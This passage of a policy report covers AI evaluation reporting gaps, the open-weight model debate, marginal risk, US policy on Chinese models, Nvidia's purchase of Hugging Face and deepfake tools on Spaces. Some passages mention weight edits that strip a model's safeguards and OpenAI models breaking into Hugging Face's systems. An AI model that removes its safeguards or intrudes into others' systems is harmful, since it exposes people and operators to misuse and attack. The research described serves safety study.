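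Developers might leave out an impact because they don't know how to measure it or because they have little to gain from publishing the result. Reuel and colleagues think that a lack of reliable methods explains much of the missing reporting on privacy and labour. It can't explain the fall in environmental reporting, since developers had reported on the environment before. One interviewee at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid the subject of the environment because they don't want to look bad. These motives fit the pattern in the reports, but ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, can't show how common they are.

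Reuel and colleagues propose legal protection for developers who report in good faith, standard templates, public tools for reporting energy use, and funding and access for outside evaluators. They recognise that new requirements could encourage superficial compliance and burden small developers. Their scores have a related weakness because they measure how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test was.

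Published results can also be hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a later coalition project that Solaiman also advised, combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. These cover capabilities as well as social impacts, and lean towards English. In 96.5% of cases, at least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing, such as how much randomness the model was allowed. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of the missing settings may be public elsewhere, because the project collects many results automatically from leaderboards.

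*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format for results, which the coalition developed with feedback from about 150 researchers and practitioners to make such comparisons easier. Evaluation Cards uses this format to show what is missing from each result. Earlier documentation schemes often relied on developers to fill in forms, and few did, so the coalition extracts most of the information itself. It sets no pass mark and imposes no penalty for gaps, but a company that worries about its reputation may feel some pressure to publish its test settings. The coalition can't extract information about energy use or working conditions that the company has never disclosed.

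## Openness and safety in policy for open-weight models

Supporters of open-weight models want governments to fund research and infrastructure for them and to avoid restricting them in advance. They argue that closed release leaves a few companies in control of an important technology, that outsiders need the weights to study and audit models, and that safeguards and policy can keep the added risk acceptable. Hugging Face makes similar arguments. Solaiman's papers are more guarded and describe benefits and risks at every level of access.

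### Who controls the model

A company that builds a product on a closed model depends on a provider who can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers had no copy to run themselves. People who download an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer does. Solaiman co-wrote a spring report on open source that applied this point to governments (Hugging Face, 2026). Public institutions can fine-tune an open-weight model on local data under their own laws, and running it on domestic hardware makes them less dependent on other countries.

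However, open models have not spread influence evenly. Plushcap's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of the spring report, describes an ecosystem dominated by a small percentage of models. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNBC that Chinese models made up 41% of the platform's downloads over the past year, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. Popularity doesn't give developers control over models that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek, for example, can't take a model back, but its users still depend on DeepSeek for the next version.

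The main objection is that this permanence protects a criminal's access to a model as well as a hospital's, since no company can take it away from either. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry statement dated 24 July, replies that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

The objection's importance depends on what the model can do. In Anthropic's response to the statement, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The disagreement is about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

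### What researchers do with the weights

The best evidence on research comes from a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) analysed 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used open-weight models in ways that required the weights, and compared them with 137 papers that used closed models. A few papers are counted twice. The table shows how often the open-weight papers used each method, and whether a closed model's API would have allowed it.

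| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's API |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Partly |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% | Partly |
| Compressing the model to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued training on large general datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | No |
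| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Only eight of the 137 papers involved fine-tuning, and Miller and colleagues had to search for those separately. OpenAI's fine-tuning service limited training data to 512 megabytes and did not show users what changed inside the model.

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. A team in Singapore identified the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that mattered most for refusing harmful requests, then edited those layers to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

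The percentages don't show what share of AI research needs model weights, because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted open-weight models. They also note that closed developers could offer deeper access but have commercial reasons not to. The original training data was not public for any of the eight model families in the study, so the results don't measure the extra value of fully open systems.

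People can use access to a model's weights to strengthen its safeguards or remove them. In one of the papers, researchers found that even minor edits to a particular layer could make a model give unaligned answers on subjects including biotechnology. The study also shows that researchers need weights, but this doesn't mean everyone should have them, since a developer could give them only to vetted researchers.

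That might be enough for audits of the most dangerous models, provided someone other than the developer chose the auditors. It would work badly for most of the research in the sample. Nearly 90% of the papers had academic authors, and many were about ordinary development work, such as improving a model's Spanish or making it small enough for a phone. Vetting each researcher would cost a lot and prevent little harm.

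### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models make possible. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful cyberattacks next year with existing tools, and 104 if a developer released a new open-weight model. The marginal risk of the release is four attacks. If an equally capable model is already available for download, the marginal risk may be close to zero.

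An open-weight model can add risk even when it is months behind closed models, because a closed model of equal ability is less useful to an attacker if its provider blocks dangerous requests and bans accounts. Each release also becomes part of the baseline against which the next is compared. If there were 100 attacks at the start and ten releases each added four, the total would reach 140, although a regulator who looked at the releases one at a time might have approved them all.

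Both sides can use the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Critics can point out that a capability closed developers guard today may be available for anyone to download within half a year. Supporters can answer that defenders can use closed models during those months to find and fix vulnerabilities, and that restrictions in one country do little if developers elsewhere publish comparable weights.

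The supporters' answer works better for software than for biology. A company can fix a software flaw in days, but Amodei points out that defending against a new virus takes years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. A lead of seven months would not be enough to prepare such a defence. The institute's estimate covers only cyber capabilities, so the lead in biology could be longer or shorter.

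The gap may change too. Amodei attributes part of China's progress to distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that new defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract. If distillation explains much of China's progress, the gap should widen. Chinese policy could have a similar effect. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing supports open models but gives equal weight to security and control, and has not decided how to balance them. If Beijing restricted releases, the argument that somebody else will publish anyway would be much weaker.

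Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers remains unsettled. The statement's signatories say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more. One case favours the signatories. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a Chinese open-weight model helped with the defence, as Sherman recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026).

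Nvidia also argued that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This is true, but it doesn't address Amodei's point about recall. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in their open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Policy therefore has the most effect before publication. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about export controls, which he thinks can work only at the right chokepoints.

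### What Hugging Face asked of the US government

In March 2025, Hugging Face (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a planned AI Action Plan. Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Solaiman submitted them on the company's behalf.

They asked the government to expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data, and to reserve some publicly funded computing for open-source projects. They also wanted tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public data collections. Publishers were selling data to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, and the filing warned that small open developers could no longer afford good training data.

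Hugging Face also proposed federal standards for measuring the energy use of AI systems, similar to Energy Star ratings on appliances. It wanted agencies to learn to evaluate the systems they buy, and to favour evaluations whose data and tools are public. It recommended documenting AI systems the way software makers list the components of their products.

The filing treats AI security mainly as an extension of ordinary cybersecurity. It proposes no mandatory test before release and no capability level at which a developer should withhold weights. Solaiman's research focuses much more on reasons for limiting access.

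Some of the filing's evidence is thin. In one place the filing reports that OlympicCoder, a small model from Hugging Face, beat Anthropic's latest model on complex maths questions, and in another that it did so at coding. Neither result would show that open models had caught up in general. The figures for the economic value of openness come largely from open-source software. Nobody can read a model's weights line by line as programmers read source code, so the comparison is better evidence about cost and adoption than about security.

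Hugging Face lists eight later filings to US agencies and Congress, the last in March 2026. Their subjects include AI standards, national research strategy, the security of AI agents and the scientific workforce. None of the titles mentions open weights, which the company addressed directly in its 2024 filing to the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

### The dispute over Chinese models

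US officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese AI developers for at least a year when the argument became public. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at adding several of them to its Entity List, which would have barred US companies from using their models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In June 2026 an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

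In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best US models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews staff article, US officials then discussed limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. These measures would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

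The industry statement appeared on 24 July. Nvidia's copy has 25 signatories, including Hugging Face, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Xinhua counted 32 signatories by the next day, including OpenAI. Google also joined that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The August copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, including new additions Amazon and SpaceX.

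The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to pay for shared datasets, evaluation tools and computing power for startups and researchers. They defended distillation as a common technique and wanted targeted legal action against unlawful copying. They did not say which capabilities, if any, would be too dangerous to release.

Hugging Face was an original signatory of the statement, which lists organisations rather than individuals. A search found no post or public remark by Solaiman about the statement or the proposed ban, so her own position on the dispute is unknown.

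Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that keeping US businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, or prevent a foreign government from secretly training a powerful model. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt.

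The last proposal is closer to a restriction than it looks. A fair test of an open-weight model would have to include attempts to remove its safeguards, because attackers will try that. If no safeguard survives, a sufficiently dangerous model fails and its developer can't publish the weights, while a closed model with the same abilities might pass because its provider can monitor users. Amodei thinks new training methods may make open-weight models safer, and that testing should settle the question. The outcome would depend heavily on who sets the pass mark. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other critics worry that such rules would entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

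### What the government did

On 4 August the White House showed the main US AI companies a framework for testing frontier models before release. It excluded open-weight models made by US companies, and officials did not plan to publish it, according to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026). The framework covered only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which developers would submit voluntarily. Xinhua's Chinese-language report *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open-weight models might be reviewed later if their capabilities improved sharply.

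The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds because testing before release matters most when the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. If US open-weight models are well behind the frontier, few would reach the threshold, and the exemption would matter little until one caught up. By then, the weights could already be public.

Zhou reports that by 15 October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation or banned their models from the commercial market. Congress was considering narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would prohibit federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would make the Pentagon exclude models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and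 Alibaba, and models that others had derived from theirs.

These bills could protect government systems from hidden flaws or foreign influence. They would do little about misuse, since an attacker doesn't need to sell software to a federal agency. A US firm that had fine-tuned a Chinese model for its product might also have to rebuild the product to keep government customers.

### Commercial interest and platform safeguards

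Hugging Face makes its money from a platform for open models, so it has a financial reason to oppose restrictions on them. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion. Nvidia gains when more people run models on their own hardware, because many of them will buy its chips. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder, support other companies' chips and cloud services, and not require customers to use Nvidia's computing.

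If Nvidia keeps those promises, users lose little. But the promises come from the buyer, and the deal is in tension with the argument that open weights prevent concentration, because Nvidia, a major chip supplier and the platform's largest contributor of open models, would own the place where most developers share them.

A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its proposed limits on chips and distillation would hold back competitors, yet Amodei's point about recalling weights is correct. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) also questioned the signatories' motives. Evidence that doesn't come from either side, such as the Georgetown study and the UK institute's estimate, therefore deserves more weight.

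The interest matters more when a company decides how much to spend on moderation. On 30 July Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to Delangue about sexual deepfakes and Spaces, a Hugging Face feature that lets people run AI tools in a web browser. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content that is made without consent or involves minors.

The letter relies on tests by AI Forensics, a watchdog group. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a woman in a photograph. In a review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed signs of checking their outputs, and none checked the prompts or images users submitted. The researchers also set up their own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content. Of the requests these Spaces received, 73% were sexual, and more than 80% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a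 person. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

These figures come from image-editing tools and don't describe the platform as a whole, but they are strong evidence against relying on written policies alone. The difficulty of recalling weights doesn't explain them, because the tools ran on Hugging Face's own site, where the company could have removed them. Removing a Space would stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run the model at home, though others could still do so.

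Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards, and reportedly said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible. Hassan asked whether it had ever tried, how many such tools it had removed, and how victims could report them. She set a deadline of 20 August.
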